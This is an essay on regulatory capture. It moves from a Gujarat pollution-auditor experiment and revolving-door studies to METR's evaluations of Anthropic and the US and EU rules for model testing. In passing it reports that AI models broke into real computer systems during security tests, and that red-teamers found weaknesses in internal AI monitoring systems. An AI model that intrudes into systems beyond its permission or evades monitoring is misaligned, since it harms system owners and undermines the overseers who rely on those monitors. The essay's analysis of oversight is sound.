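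Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Competition had also pushed fees so low that they often didn't cover the cost of proper measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. In the control group, the factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. To find out how accurate the reports were, independent technicians measured pollution at the same places soon after the audits. The results for particles in the air were:

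| Control group | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors had evidently written down figures just low enough to pass. If 59 of 100 factories were over the limit and auditors reported no more than 7, they passed at least 52 of the 59, a false acceptance rate of at least 88%. More time would not have helped, because the auditors were not trying to find violations.

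Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once for the 233 factories in the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was well above the usual rate.
- Technicians repeated a random fifth of the measurements, and the auditors knew that this would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed with the repeat measurements.

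Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Many auditors worked in both groups, and the same auditor reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations. Once auditors reported such violations, these factories risked those penalties.

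The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, since every treated factory got the whole package. The pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest, but auditors and factories were also learning how the new system worked, so comparing the two years gives only suggestive evidence.

The parts of the reform seem to depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random can still save effort by inventing a figure, or take a bribe. Repeat measurements make both risky, but if factories could still choose their auditors, honest auditors would lose business. The higher fee also matters because even an honest auditor can't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. An overseer who copies only the cheapest part of the reform has no evidence that it would work alone.

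Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. The reform took little of the regulator's time, which is its main attraction for an overseer with few staff. The technicians checked a fifth of the measurements, which made the rest more believable.

### The prospect of a job

Many of a regulator's staff go on to work for the firms they oversee, although they receive no money from those firms while they are regulators. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

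*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) similarly found that credit rating agency analysts who moved to a company they had been rating gave it more favourable ratings before they left.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US laws on financial markets. Those who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally won tougher outcomes while at the agency, although there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people moved from regulators to banks when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks hired them because they understood demanding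 rules, not to repay favours.

The difference may lie in what the future employer can see and what it wants from a hire. A company knows whether an examiner granted its patents, and a lenient examiner has already helped it. A law firm that defends companies gains nothing from hiring a lawyer who was a weak opponent, but it can use one who knows how to win cases. A ban on taking industry jobs might therefore make patent examiners stricter and SEC lawyers less ambitious. It could also make experts harder to recruit, and so increase the dependence on industry knowledge described in McCarty's model.

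Daniel Carpenter, who also studied drug review deadlines, and the historian David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture too readily. They argue that a rule that benefits an industry doesn't by itself prove capture. Someone who alleges capture should be able to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about.

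In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter models a drug regulator that learns about companies and wants to protect its own reputation. Such a regulator can look captured because it can approve the drugs of large, established companies faster than those of newcomers, even if no company influences it. Lack of time can also look like capture, since Frakes and Wasserman's hurried patent examiners would have favoured applicants even if no applicant had ever offered an examiner a job.

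Carpenter and Moss's standard is demanding, and companies rarely record an intention to corrupt their regulator, so an overseer who waits for proof of intent may leave real capture uncorrected for years. But choosing a remedy usually depends more on knowing what caused the problem than on knowing who is to blame. If patent examiners have too little time, banning them from industry jobs won't produce better patents. A duty to disclose documents helps whether a company withheld them deliberately or through disorganisation.

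### Evaluators who need the company's permission

The most capable AI models and the records of how they behave often exist only inside the company that developed them. An evaluator may therefore depend on the company's consent to examine them, even if it takes no money from the company and has the expertise it needs.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens to use them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* for August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it reviews.

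METR's access to Anthropic has grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and some further evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. In May 2026, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR also issued an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Yet the updated review notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was justified.

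### METR's two reviews in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of different parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August. METR had very different access for each review.

The October review examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

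Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less faith in the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

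The second review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had internal benchmark scores, training data and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, far more than most outside evaluators get.

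The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

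Unreleased models made a large difference to what METR could see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate based on public information had been about 1.7. Someone who watches only product launches may learn about a model months after the company's staff started using it to build the next one.

METR could also compare the private version of Anthropic's report with the public one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

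The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is meant to give early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### What the redactions hide

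METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

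This right to describe the gaps is valuable because readers of METR's assessment, like the sceptical board in Milgrom and Roberts's model, know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. But they can't assume that the missing evidence would embarrass Anthropic, because a company with nothing to hide about safety would still want to keep its research methods from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation.

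Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the assessment. He also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version from Anthropic, which would let someone check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

METR's access had other limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Hands-on testing can find things that documents leave out. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found several new weaknesses.

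A request for records can lead a company to find problems it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and had found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were gathering files for METR then came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. If METR's team had spent all its 1,100 hours on those 9.2 million, it would have had less than half a second for each. Outside evaluators at this scale have to rely on the company's search tools, so they also need to test whether those tools work.

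### Whether such an evaluator is independent

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access much like an employee's. The company wrote that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and that they need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not hold shares in the company. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

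Gyges (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that such an arrangement would not be a real check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many of METR's staff under the rules for financial auditors. He also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

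METR's record eases part of this concern. An evaluator afraid of losing access would be unlikely to have called a report far from adequate, or to have pointed out that a public statement was less informative than the private one. But published criticism can't show which requests METR decided not to make, or which findings it softened. Gyges' point about authority also holds. The FAA can ground a plane and Gujarat's regulator can close a factory, while METR can only publish what it found. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain but could not restore its access.

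The Gujarat experiment suggests remedies. Its central fund is less important here because Anthropic pays METR nothing, but Anthropic does choose its evaluators. A public body could assign them instead, and a second team could repeat part of the work, which would require Anthropic to show the redacted evidence to at least one more group. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

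### What the rules give evaluators in the US and the EU

Governments can make access less dependent on a company's goodwill, but the United States has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers to let a government institute test models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the testers may examine.

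The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way.

| | US voluntary framework | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
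| Who tests | The government | The developer and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release | At least 20 working days, as a guide to what is adequate for most tests |
| Access | Terms not public | Enough for the test, including versions with few safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal workings |
| If a developer refuses | No formal penalty in the framework | The Commission can demand access under the AI Act and impose fines |

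The two periods are almost the same length, since 20 working days are four weeks. But 30 days is the most that US testers can expect, while 20 working days is meant as a minimum for most tests in the EU. Both are far shorter than the 11 weeks that METR spent on a single question. A week lost to technical problems would use up about a quarter of either.

US developers are also under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, which is why Lawfare describes the system as licensing in practice. Export controls are a powerful threat for the government to hold, but evaluators still have no defined right to see a document or run a test.

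The EU's rules also have gaps. Under the code, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, and the developer usually makes that comparison first. It also doesn't need them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, which could happen often because few organisations have the necessary skills. A developer that does find evaluators can normally choose and pay them itself, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.
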